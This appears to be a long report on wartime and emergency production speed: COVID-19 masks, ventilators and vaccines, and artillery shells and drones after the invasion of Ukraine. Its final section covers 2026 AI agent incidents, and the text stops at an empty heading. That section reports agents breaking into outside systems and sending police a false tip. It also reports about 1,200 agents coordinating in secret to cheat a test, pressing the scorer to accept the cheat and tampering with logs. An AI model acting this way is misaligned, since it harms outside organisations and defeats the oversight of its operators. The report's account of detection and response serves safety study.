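Halting activity slowed the epidemic but did not end it. In the five weeks before April 1, new recorded cases worldwide grew 2.4-fold each week, from 5,700 a week to 479,000. For the next five weeks, they stayed between 500,000 and 600,000 a week. Many countries then relaxed their restrictions, and by November weekly cases had reached 4 million.

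## COVID-19: making masks, ventilators and vaccines

Governments could close schools and offices with an order, but hospitals needed more masks and ventilators than existing factories could make, and no vaccine existed. China raised its mask production to nearly six times the normal rate within about five weeks of locking down Wuhan. American and British manufacturers needed about five months to deliver large numbers of ventilators, and nearly all arrived too late for the first wave. Americans had received 100 million vaccine doses fourteen months after scientists in China published the virus's genome.

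### Masks

China made about 20 million masks a day before the outbreak, according to Bermingham and Tan in *Coronavirus* (2020). By February 29, 2020, it was making 116 million a day, nearly six times as many. China Daily reported the government's claim that this was 1,100 percent more than on February 1, which implies that factories were then making fewer than 10 million a day. Part of this twelvefold increase came from reopening existing factories, because the Lunar New Year holiday and travel restrictions had kept many workers at home.

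Some of the new masks came from companies that had never made masks before. A factory in Quanzhou had produced diapers for more than ten years before it began making masks that February. Diapers and masks both use nonwoven fabric, and the machines that assemble masks are fairly simple. They fold several layers, weld them together and attach ear loops. An automated line usually makes 35 to 200 masks a minute, according to the OECD. At 100 a minute around the clock, fewer than 700 lines could have produced China's whole increase over normal output. The government also promised to buy any surplus, so manufacturers had less reason to worry that demand would later fall.

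The filter in the middle of the mask was harder to obtain. It is made of melt-blown fabric, which catches particles too small for ordinary cloth to stop. A machine melts plastic and forces it through rows of tiny nozzles into jets of hot air, which stretch it into fibers less than a thousandth of a millimeter thick. The fibers land in a tangled sheet, and an electric charge helps them attract particles. A production line for the fabric could cost more than $4 million and normally took months to deliver, so a mask maker that bought new assembly lines could still be unable to use them for lack of fabric.

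Chinese companies expanded this step too. *Chinese face mask makers to meet global demand as COVID-19 spreads overseas* (CGTN, 2020) reports that one fabric maker told the state broadcaster it had raised its capacity to 10 tons a day. The company normally exported 30 percent of its fabric but was now supplying Chinese customers first. The state oil company Sinopec built a melt-blown plant in Beijing in 12 days. It made 4 tons a day, enough for about 6 million surgical masks or 1.2 million N95s, the tight-fitting respirators that protect health workers from airborne particles. Each N95 therefore used about five times as much of the scarce fabric as a surgical mask.

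This difference complicates the comparison with the United States. Only 1.66 million of the 116 million masks China made each day were N95s, or about 50 million N95s a month. The American company 3M said it was making 35 million N95s a month in its US plants in March. It had kept machines in reserve since the SARS epidemic and used them to double its worldwide output in about two months. Further growth required new equipment, and 3M's US output did not reach about 95 million a month until the end of the year. Worldwide, 3M made 550 million masks in 2019 and planned to make 2 billion in 2020, according to the World Economic Forum's *Coronavirus* (2020).

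Other American manufacturers remembered that demand had collapsed after the last emergency. Prestige Ameritech, a Texas company, had expanded during the 2009 swine flu pandemic and nearly went bankrupt afterward. In January 2020 it told federal health officials that it could restart four idle N95 lines in a dire situation, but they did not take up the offer. Manufacturers in 1940 had also worried that demand would collapse and leave their plants idle.

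Officials initially estimated that the country would need 300 million masks in 2020. By September, federal agencies had ordered almost three times as many N95s and similar respirators, according to GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2020). Starting in mid-April, they had also funded five projects to expand N95 production, which they expected to yield 450 million extra respirators by January 2021 and 822 million a year once complete. Contracts to expand production of the filter material came later, between mid-May and late July, although a shortage of filters could have left the new respirator lines idle.

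Imports filled part of the gap. US mask imports rose more than 15-fold, according to the OECD's *Supply chains at work helping the world fight COVID-19*. Most of the world depended on China, which exported about 224 billion masks between March and December 2020, or more than 700 million a day. But importers had to check quality, and several countries, including the United States, rejected substandard batches. US regulators advised hospitals to stop decontaminating and reusing N95s only in April 2021, about a year after the first contracts to expand production.

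### General Motors and Ventec

Converting a factory to make ventilators is much harder than adding a mask line, because a ventilator has hundreds of parts and a fault can kill the patient. In March, New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, said his state needed at least 30,000 more ventilators before the expected peak in mid-April. The federal government had sent 400. According to The Post-Journal's *Becoming ventilator king may result in unexpected glut* (2020), internal White House projections put the national need at 130,000.

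The federal stockpile had 16,660 ventilators ready when it began sending them out in March. Another 2,109 were unavailable because the government had let a maintenance contract lapse the previous summer, The New York Times reported in *A Ventilator Stockpile, With One Hitch* (2020).

Ventec Life Systems, a small company near Seattle, already made a suitable ventilator. Its first calls with General Motors were on March 17 and 18, according to General Motors (2020). The two companies found suppliers for hundreds of parts, designed a new production process, converted a GM electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, and hired workers, according to Just Auto's *GM Kokomo plant will ship first 600 ventilators by end of April*.

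On March 27, Trump ordered the health department to use the Defense Production Act to make GM accept ventilator contracts. The 1950 law lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other business. GM and Ventec had already announced that they would build ventilators in Kokomo, and GM had said it would do so with or without an order (Michigan Public, 2020). The order therefore doesn't explain why GM started, although legal priority could have helped it get parts.

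The formal contract followed on April 8. It was worth $489.4 million and required 6,132 ventilators by June 1 and 30,000 by August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act (DPA) and the COVID-19 Pandemic*. On April 14, General Motors announced the start of mass production, and the first machines reached hospitals within days. The company expected to ship about 600 that month. It delivered the 30,000th on August 31, five and a half months after the first call.

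Copying a working design let GM deliver its first 600 ventilators in a month, but these were only 2 percent of the order. In 1942, carmakers also built their first tanks long before their plants reached volume production.

### Britain's Ventilator Challenge

The British government appealed to industry on March 16, initially asking for 30,000 ventilators in two weeks. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into how government increased the number of ventilators* (2020) cites a later paper for ministers, which said this target was only meant to "wake up the industry." The government received more than 5,000 offers of help.

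The Cabinet Office didn't have time to find the best ventilator design before paying for production, so it financed 18 devices from 17 participants at once. It paid for each device's design work, parts and factory space until the device failed its tests or was no longer needed. Of this money, £113 million went on designs, parts and capacity that the government never used. Officials thought five of the rejected products could have passed with more time. All four models they bought were existing machines or modifications of them, while the new designs, including one by Dyson, were not ready in time.

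Penlon, a specialist firm that normally made 40 to 50 machines a month, supplied more than three-quarters of the total. It simplified one of its anesthesia machines into a ventilator, which a group that included Ford, Airbus, Siemens and McLaren helped manufacture. Each ventilator had 582 different components. On March 26, before the regulator had approved the device, the government agreed to pay for enough parts to build 30,000. This let the group place large orders early, which helped it get parts ahead of its suppliers' other customers.

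Britain's medical regulator said approval could normally take 18 to 24 months, but it cleared Penlon's ventilator under emergency rules in time for the first deliveries on April 13. Production accelerated in May as the regulator approved more factories, and by early July the group had built about 11,700 ventilators. That was roughly 90 times Penlon's usual monthly rate. Ventec reported an 80-fold increase. Both companies started from a very small base, and much larger manufacturers did most of the expansion.

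### Machines that came after the peak

British hospitals needed the most ventilators in the week of April 13. By then, the Challenge had produced about 200 of the 15,100 machines it would deliver by August 3, so almost 99 percent arrived after the peak. Buying existing ventilators was only slightly faster. The health department had received about 400 by the same week and 5,900 by August. Countries were bidding against one another. In the second half of March, the British government ordered a Chinese model for about £9,000 each, and in early April it paid about £50,000 each for the same model, including transport.

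The United States also received nearly all its new ventilators too late. General Electric and Ford, for example, had until July 13 to deliver 50,000, according to the American Hospital Association's *HHS adds ventilator deal with GE*. Later, when GM was about to hand its ventilator business to Ventec, the stockpile held 95,713 machines, more than 94,000 of them from pandemic orders. The government had distributed only 15,057, according to 24x7, a trade magazine on medical equipment maintenance.

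Hospitals managed because fewer patients needed ventilators than officials had feared. Around the British peak, COVID-19 patients occupied 2,849 ventilator beds in England, and another 2,938 were empty. Planners' worst-case estimates had fallen from 90,000 beds at the beginning of March to 17,500 on March 24 and 6,200 on April 8, as they gained better data and people stayed home. Staying home reduced the need for ventilators before factories could make more, and doctors learned to treat more patients without them.

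Dan Adelman, a professor of operations management, told the Press Herald that the United States ordered about twice as many ventilators as its worst case required. But a country that waits until it is certain of demand will order too late, and the unused machines remained available for later waves. Meg Hillier, who chaired the British Parliament's spending watchdog, praised the government's speed but said Britain was lucky that the worst case didn't come before the ventilators did, according to the BBC's *Coronavirus*.

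### What the Defense Production Act achieved

American agencies had used the Defense Production Act and similar funding 43 times by the end of September 2020, in awards initially worth about $3.9 billion. Some gave government contracts priority over other orders, and others paid companies to expand. A priority order can take effect within days, but it mostly changes who gets scarce goods first, as officials had discovered with metals in 1942. Expansion increases the supply but takes longer. Of the first 18 expansion projects, 12 were due to finish between January and November 2021.

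GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) credits these measures with prioritizing the delivery of more than 800 million N95s, adding more than 50 million N95s a month to production capacity and supporting vaccine manufacturing. Companies generally told the auditors that the law gave them timely access to materials and helped them expand faster than they could have alone, but they had received government contracts or money and so had some reason to be positive. Agencies had also failed to label most of the priority contracts in the federal database, which made the contracts' overall effect hard to measure.

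Health officials had little practice using the Defense Production Act, although the military used it routinely. GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2025) counts more than 2.5 million priority ratings between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, including for warships and military aircraft. But in 2020 only 3 of the health department's 20 contracting officers had experience with these ratings, and the department had offered no formal training. A 2019 pandemic exercise had shown that participants didn't understand how the law applied to medical shortages, but the department had not acted on the exercise's recommendations when the virus arrived.

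The US Government Accountability Office recommended in 2008 that agencies consider attaching priority ratings to contracts before an emergency. Governments preparing for a hostile AI could do this with contracts for power equipment or other essentials, and let the officials who would use the contracts practice with them.

### Designing and testing a vaccine

The American biotech company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health took two days to design a vaccine once the virus's genome was public. Testing it and making enough of it took much longer.

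| Date | Days after the genome | Step |
|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2020 | 0 | A full genome is public |
| January 13 | 2 | Moderna and government scientists settle on the vaccine's genetic sequence |
| February 7 | 27 | Moderna finishes the first batch for human trials |
| March 16 | 65 | The first volunteer receives a dose |
| July 27 | 198 | Large trials of the Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines begin |
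| November 9 | 303 | Pfizer and BioNTech announce that their vaccine works |
| December 11 | 335 | US regulators authorize the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use |
| December 18 | 342 | US regulators authorize the Moderna vaccine for emergency use |
| March 12, 2021 | 426 | Americans have received 100 million doses of COVID-19 vaccines |

Both vaccines contain messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. After an injection, cells use the instructions to make the spike protein from the surface of the virus, and the immune system then prepares to attack it. Scientists can adapt such a vaccine to a new virus by changing the instructions while keeping most of the manufacturing process the same.

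The two-day design time would have been impossible without many years of earlier research. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that chemical changes could make mRNA much less likely to trigger harmful inflammation. Others developed the tiny fat particles that carry mRNA into cells. SARS in 2003 and MERS, a related disease discovered in 2012, had led scientists to study the coronavirus spike. By 2017 they had found that changing two of its building blocks kept it in a shape that produced a better immune response. Moderna was already working with the National Institutes of Health, and BioNTech, a German company, had worked with Pfizer on a flu vaccine since 2018.

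The vaccine trials took nine months from the first dose to the first US authorization. Small trials tested safety and dose size, then more than 70,000 volunteers joined the large Pfizer and Moderna trials. Researchers gave half of them a placebo and waited for people to fall ill. The wait was shorter because the virus was spreading rapidly. The final analyses included 170 cases of COVID-19 in the Pfizer trial and 196 in Moderna's, and each vaccine prevented roughly 95 percent of cases. Existing networks for HIV vaccine trials helped recruit volunteers and run the Moderna trial.

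Some scientists proposed deliberately infecting young, healthy volunteers to find out sooner whether a vaccine worked. This might have saved some time, but researchers first had to prepare a suitable virus strain and find a safe dose. Regulators would also have needed safety data from many thousands of people, including older ones. They required at least two months of safety follow-up for half the participants in the large trials, so faster evidence that the vaccine worked would not have removed the whole delay.

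### Paying for factories before the results

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint program of the health and defense departments, on May 15, 2020. It aimed for 300 million vaccine doses, with the first available by January 2021. Companies usually wait for good trial results before they build large factories, since many vaccines fail. The program paid several companies to expand their plants and make doses while the trials were still running. The government would lose the money spent on any vaccine that failed, but doses of a successful one would be ready immediately.

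The program supported six vaccines based on three technologies, so a problem with one technology would not stop all six. Moderna received almost $1 billion for development and, in August, an order worth about $1.5 billion for its first 100 million doses. Officials gave manufacturers priority for scarce materials and arranged visas for foreign technicians needed to install equipment. They also ordered syringes in May, seven months before a vaccine was available, and funded a project to make another 540 million syringes a year.

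Pfizer's success makes it harder to judge how much Operation Warp Speed accelerated vaccines. Pfizer took no US government money for development or factories, yet American regulators authorized its vaccine first. It was rich enough to bear the financial risk itself, and in July 2020 the government had agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if regulators cleared the vaccine. Moderna had never brought a product to market and probably could not have expanded production as much without public money. The program therefore probably did more to increase the number of doses available in early 2021 than to bring forward the first authorization.

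Money did not solve every problem. In early 2021, an ingredient mix-up ruined up to 15 million doses' worth of Johnson & Johnson vaccine at a Baltimore plant that the government had paid to reserve. AstraZeneca received up to $1.2 billion and an order for 300 million doses, but American regulators never authorized its vaccine.

Factories also needed time to reach full output. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people in December 2020, but Americans received only about 3 million doses that month, partly because local clinics were slow to organize vaccinations. By the end of January, manufacturers had released about 64 million doses, roughly a third of the 200 million due by the end of March. Americans had received about 240 million doses by May 2021. If companies had waited for the November results before expanding, and then needed six months to start production, few doses would have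 been available by then.

### Production times

The times for ventilators start when manufacturers began to organize production, because much of the work came before the formal contracts. The time for American N95s starts with the first federal contract to expand production, which came after 3M had already started using its spare machines.

| Product | Starting point | Output reached | Production time |
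|---|---|---|---|
| Masks in China | Wuhan's lockdown | 116 million a day, nearly six times normal output | 37 days |
| N95s in the United States | first federal expansion contract | about 95 million a month from 3M's US plants | about 8.5 months |
| GM and Ventec ventilators | first call | first deliveries, then 30,000 machines | about 1 month, then 5.5 months |
| Britain's Ventilator Challenge | appeal to industry | 15,100 machines | 20 weeks |
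| COVID-19 vaccines in the United States | published genome | 100 million doses given | 14 months, or 10 from the launch of Operation Warp Speed |

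## Ukraine: artillery shells and drones after the 2022 invasion

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022, after American officials had publicly warned of it for months. The case therefore shows little about how societies react to surprise, but it does test whether industry can still expand as fast as it did in 1942. The United States and Europe tried to make more artillery shells, which they had manufactured for more than a century. Ukraine built up production of small attack drones, which it had hardly made before the war, and drone production grew much faster than shell production.

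### Shell output since 2022

Each month before the invasion, the United States made about 14,000 of NATO's standard heavy shells, which are 155 millimeters wide. In early 2023 Ukraine was firing 4,000 to 7,000 artillery rounds a day and Russia 20,000 to 50,000, according to EU estimates in The Guardian's *EU agrees deal to send 1m artillery shells to replenish Ukraine stocks*. A month of prewar American production would have lasted Ukraine two to four days, so the United States sent shells from its stocks. Donations, exports and training have since used up more than 3.6 million rounds, as Altman (2026) reports in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*.

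The U.S. Army set a goal of 100,000 shells a month by October 2025. Output had doubled to about 28,000 a month by the autumn of 2023, and in 2025 an Army spokesman put it at 40,000. He also said the goal had slipped to mid-2026 and blamed supply chains and raw materials, according to Defense Daily's *Army’s Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*.

The Army missed the later date too. In July 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general put March output at 36,000 rounds a month in *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026), according to Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). The Army confirmed that the figure still held in July, according to Portal Obronny's *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu*. Output may have fallen since 2025, or the two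 figures may count different things, but growth had clearly stalled. At 36,000 a month, replacing 3.6 million rounds would take more than eight years, even if nobody fired any in the meantime.

In March 2023, European governments agreed to aim for one million rounds for Ukraine within twelve months (Council of the EU, *Delivery and joint procurement of ammunition for Ukraine*, 2023). They planned to donate from stocks, buy shells jointly and help manufacturers expand. Early in 2024 Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, said 330,000 rounds had been delivered, mainly from stocks, and that he expected 524,000 by the March deadline (*Informal Foreign Affairs Council (Defence)*). The total had passed 980,000 by November 11 (Babel, *The EU has already handed Ukraine more than 980,000 shells*). Soon afterward, about eight months past the deadline, Borrell announced that the EU had delivered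 the promised million (Ukrinform, *EU delivers promised one million ammunition rounds to Ukraine*).

Europe did better after that. It supplied two million large-caliber rounds in 2025, on schedule, and by early 2026 the EU's defense commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, said the EU was making more than two million shells a year, according to *EU produces more than 2 million shells per year*, from the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET. European plants had made roughly 300,000 a year before the invasion. This implies that production multiplied by about 1.6 each year, close to the 1.7 that Denain and Rivière give for the United States and the EU together. The American average up to March 2026 was only about 1.26, a doubling time of three years. However, the European figure comes from the official in charge of the policy, and the American one comes from an inspector who has good reason to look for shortfalls.

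### What held shells back

The shell body is a forged steel part about 30 inches long that weighs roughly 75 pounds, according to an Army contract notice on the procurement site HigherGov. Workers shape it from a special alloy, machine it and weld on a band that grips the barrel's rifling. Another plant then fills it with explosive. Other factories often make the fuze, primer and propellant.

Four plants supply the Army's shell bodies. Breaking Defense gives their planned and actual monthly output:

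| Plant | Planned bodies per month | Actual, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |

The Mesquite plant failed because General Dynamics tried to save time. The Army gave the company the contract in November 2022. New machinery for the current shell, the M795, would have taken longer to obtain, so the company adapted available equipment built for the M107, a slightly shorter and lighter shell from 1958. The Army spent $469 million and opened the plant in May 2024, but by March 2026 it had not produced a single shell body that met the specifications. General Dynamics has since agreed to replace the equipment and to contribute its own money, $200 million according to Altman, who cites Bloomberg. The Army now expects 20,000 bodies a month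 from Mesquite and another 9,000 from other suppliers by December 2028.

The inspector general called the shells' metal bodies the limiting factor for reaching 100,000 rounds a month, according to Military Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (2026). But the four plants made about 46,000 bodies a month when the Army was getting 36,000 finished rounds, so something else was probably limiting production too. The Army had also missed its goal for filling and packing shells. It expects to be able to fill 140,000 a month by December 2027, far more than it will have bodies for.

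Explosives and propellant need their own factories. The United States had stopped making TNT in 1986 and relied on imports, some of them from Ukraine. It didn't order a new TNT plant until November 2024. *US Army awards key contracts to further enhance 155mm artillery production capacity* describes contracts worth more than $961 million in all, most of them for propellant. The propellant contracts covered the packing of 2.2 million charges of one type. Crews load up to five of these charges for a single long-range shot, so they might last for only 440,000 shots, less than five months' worth at the target rate of shell production. European propellant makers depended heavily on China for the cotton fibers they make into nitrocellulose.

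France shows how one weak supplier can endanger a whole program. It made 30,000 shells in 2022, makes 60,000 a year now and wants to make 150,000 in 2029, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armement : la France veut multiplier sa production d'obus par cinq* (2026). The government ordered the expansion, including a new explosive-filling plant, on November 12, 2026. Less than three weeks earlier, the only French company able to forge shell bodies had gone into receivership. Officials were talking to four possible buyers.

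Short contracts discourage companies from adding capacity. A forge takes years to pay for itself, but the Pentagon long bought munitions one year at a time, according to Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'*. The Pentagon signed seven-year contracts for some missiles only in 2026, after a war with Iran depleted its stocks. That November, congressional auditors found that it still had no overarching plan to match munitions production and funding to its requirements, as Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*.

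The government also had few alternatives when a supplier performed badly. General Dynamics runs three of the four body plants. An Army notice on SamSearch raises the limit on one of the company's contracts to $906 million under a rule that applies when only one responsible source exists.

### Ukraine's drones

Most of Ukraine's new drones are FPV ("first-person view") drones. The pilot wears goggles that show the drone's camera feed and steers the drone into the target. Counts of Ukraine's drone production are rough, particularly for the first two years, and don't all include the same types.

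| Year | Drones made in Ukraine |
|---|---|
| 2022 | probably several thousand |
| 2023 | 300,000 to 800,000 |
| 2024 | about 2.2 million |
| 2025 | about 4 million |
| 2026 | 5 to 6 million (outside analysts) or 10 million (government) |

The outside estimates for 2025 and 2026, which include naval drones, come from TechRadar's *'More than any other country in the world'*. The government's figure comes from President Volodymyr Zelensky, who said in July 2026 that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and would reach 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). A month earlier he had given 10 million as a forecast for all of 2026 (Kostenko, *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість*, 2026). TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions de drones* describes the government's figure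 as capacity, which can be much higher than output if the government can't afford to buy everything. In November Yegor Firsov, a serving soldier and former member of parliament, gave a figure of 8 to 9 million for FPV drones alone, but this too was a plan for the year (UA.News, *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*, 2026).

It seems safest to treat 10 million as a target until someone publishes full-year deliveries. Between 2024 and 2026 the annual growth multiplier was about 1.6 using the middle of the lower estimate and 2.1 using the government's figure, so the doubling time was 11 to 18 months. Denain and Rivière's multiplier for FPV drones worldwide is only 1.32, presumably because hobbyists elsewhere were already buying many.

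An FPV drone needs a frame, four motors with propellers, a battery, a camera, radios and a small circuit board that keeps it stable. Drone racers had been buying these parts online for years. A few people with soldering irons could assemble drones in a rented room, and some volunteers did it at home. A new workshop could start within weeks, and Ukraine could add hundreds of them without building a large factory. There was also no single plant for Russian missiles to destroy. The government helped by lifting import duties on parts and allowing drone makers higher profits than other arms suppliers.

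Drone makers got quick feedback from the soldiers who flew their drones. When Russian jamming blocked one radio frequency, makers could switch to another, and some later replaced the radio link with a long optical fiber that unwinds behind the drone. Under a scheme introduced during the war, units earn points for confirmed hits and exchange them for the drones they prefer, so orders go to the companies whose products work. The defense ministry also approves new products quickly. It cleared 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, more than six a day, and Ukrainian companies made nearly 91 percent of them, according to UA.News.

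### The Chinese parts

Chinese factories made most of the motors, batteries, cameras and electronics in these drones, at least in the first years. The factories already mass-produced these parts for civilian buyers, so Ukraine had to expand only assembly. In 1942, by contrast, American industry had to increase its supply of aluminum and engines as well as its output of aircraft.

This dependence gave China some control over Ukrainian production. In September 2023 China began restricting exports of some drones and parts, and Ukrainian makers often had to buy through intermediaries. Some companies then started making their own frames, motors and circuit boards. In March 2025 one firm, Vyriy, delivered a batch of 1,000 FPV drones that it said contained no Chinese components. Three years into the war, this was still unusual enough to make the news. Published estimates of the remaining Chinese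 share vary widely, and even a part made in Ukraine may contain Chinese magnets or battery cells.

Ukraine's record is therefore good evidence of how fast a country can assemble drones while another country keeps selling it the parts, but much weaker evidence of what a country could do if that trade stopped.

### Why drones grew faster than shells

A shell has fewer moving parts than a drone but is harder to make to an acceptable standard. It has to survive violent acceleration in the barrel, and one that bursts too early can kill the gun crew. Armies therefore insist on particular alloys, tight tolerances and test firings, and a new supplier may need years to qualify. When an FPV drone is faulty, the army usually loses only a few hundred dollars and a chance to hit a target. Plants that handle explosives by the ton must also space their buildings far apart and get permits, whereas a drone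 workshop can leave the warhead for soldiers to attach near the front.

Civilian demand matters at least as much. Only armies buy 155 mm shell bodies, so when orders fell after the Cold War, the forges that made them closed or shrank. Civilian demand kept the market for drone parts growing without help from defense ministries.

Kubilius also blames a European preference for sophisticated missiles. In The Irish Times' *Europe is losing arms race and must abandon ‘haute couture’ missiles* (2026), he says European companies cannot produce such missiles in quantity, while Ukrainians settle for "good enough." He expected Ukraine to build about 700 of its Flamingo cruise missiles in 2026, compared with fewer than 300 cruise missiles made in the EU. He wants EU countries to accept one another's tests and certificates. That would help with shells as well, but it wouldn't add any capacity to forge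 steel.

Ukraine turned to FPV drones partly because it was short of shells. Drones can't replace artillery completely, since jamming and bad weather often stop them, but they let Ukraine keep fighting while shell production lagged. A society that cannot quickly make more of what it has lost may do better with a substitute it can assemble from ordinary goods.

### The comparison with 1942

American war production peaked 50 months after war broke out in Europe in 1939. Fifty months after the invasion of Ukraine, American shell output was about two and a half times its prewar level and had stopped growing. This was partly because the United States never mobilized. Nobody had attacked it, carmakers went on making cars, and military spending was only about 3 percent of national output, a small fraction of its share during World War II. If the government had acted as urgently as it did in 1942,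 it could have ordered many companies to set up forges at once, so that one failure would have mattered less.

But a lack of urgency explains only part of the slow growth. The Army paid for the Mesquite plant within the first year of the war and accepted a risky method to go faster, yet the plant made nothing usable in more than three years. The country also has less industry to convert. Manufacturing employs about 8 percent of American workers today, compared with roughly a third in 1943. Ukraine's drones and China's masks suggest that wartime speed is still possible for goods that civilian suppliers can largely provide. No Western country has shown that speed since 2022 for products that need specialized forges and explosives plants.

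### Production times

The times for shells and drones start at the invasion unless the table gives a later promise.

| Product | Output reached | Production time |
|---|---|---|
| US shells | 2.5 times the prewar rate | less than 4 years |
| US shells | 100,000 a month | not reached after 53 months |
| European shells | more than 2 million a year | about 4 years |
| EU shells for Ukraine | 1 million delivered, many from stocks | about 20 months from the March 2023 promise |
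| Ukrainian drones | 1 million in a year | less than 3 years, or at most 12 months from Zelensky's pledge of December 2023 |
| Ukrainian drones | 10 million a year | about 31 months from the same pledge, if the government's figure is right |

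## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and a government exercise

In 2026, several AI companies discovered that their agents had entered other organizations' computer systems without permission. An agent is an AI model that can act on its own, for instance by running programs and opening web pages. The agents were working on tasks their developers had set, mostly tests, and went far beyond what the developers intended. None of these incidents was a takeover attempt, and no country reorganized its economy in response. But people had to notice, stop and report AI systems that were breaking their operators' rules, and the records give dates for most of those steps. A role-playing exercise that the research organization RAND ran in 2025 provides useful evidence about how people might respond to a larger attack.

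### Four incidents

The best-documented incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and 13, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on July 16, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face knew an AI agent was responsible, but not which model powered it, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports.

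| Event | Detection | Containment | Disclosure | Government action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models enter three organizations' systems, from April | by July 30 | outside hacking tests halted, riskier training paused for several weeks | July 30 | none known |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal, June 18 | August | no date known | Australian government told on September 10 | none known |
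| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face, July 11 to 13 | by July 16 at Hugging Face; traced by OpenAI on July 20 | by July 16 at Hugging Face; July 20 to 29 at OpenAI | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | Senate inquiry in September |
| OpenAI research model reaches the internet, September 20 | same day | wider pause until October 1 | by September 25 | none known |

Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures for its incidents. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, though the models' instructions described an offline simulation. This account comes from *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a December TechRadar column by the co-founder of a security company. Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

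The four cases are a small sample. The column counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The columnist thinks the real number is above 80, though his company has a commercial interest in the problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has documented 44. METR's count also includes agents that faked results. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

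### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI could have acted sooner. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On June 27, a security alert led staff to a hacking test that was still running, and the responders on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They shut the service down, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and allowed testing to resume on July 7, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

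OpenAI says in its August 26 technical report that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the agents' messages or understand their significance. The governments that hesitated in February 2020, by contrast, had information about the threat they faced.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed, and OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some could have led to an earlier response. Hindsight is a fair defense for the May messages, which might have seemed merely odd, but a weaker one for June 27, because responders had already linked the suspicious activity to the right test.

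Tracing the breach then depended on cooperation. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer worried about its own data. A separate alert on July 19 revealed the activity of OpenAI's agents, and the next day OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored. When OpenAI called to warn Hugging Face, it learned that the company had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Both companies wanted to identify the source of the breach and were willing to compare evidence, which a defender could not count on if the attack came from a hostile state or from an AI that hid its activity.

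Some incidents stayed hidden much longer. On July 18 an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide, and nobody detected it for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare portal breach 84 days after its agent got in. In the Hugging Face case, the company had noticed the intrusion itself and announced it, so OpenAI could compare its own findings with a public report.

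### What the agents wanted

Three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices reviewing what the agents had done and why. Two, including Ajeya Cotra, worked for METR, and the third came from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board between July 7 and 13, although each was supposed to work alone. Within four hours, they found a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. This is good evidence that the agents were pursuing a test score and had no plan to seize power. It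 also shows that agents can coordinate for days without being told to.

The investigators said OpenAI had withheld nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report noted otherwise. But OpenAI had decided which days counted as part of the incident, and the investigators had only six days to examine the work of 1,200 agents. METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyze their training data.

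Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the breach more dramatically, saying in November that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure," as quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agents did gain full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for much of July, but it could still stop them once it knew what they were doing.

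OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the breach a "warning shot." Cotra also calls it a "warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence and adds that it may be the last one people get.

### Shutting down models and pausing training

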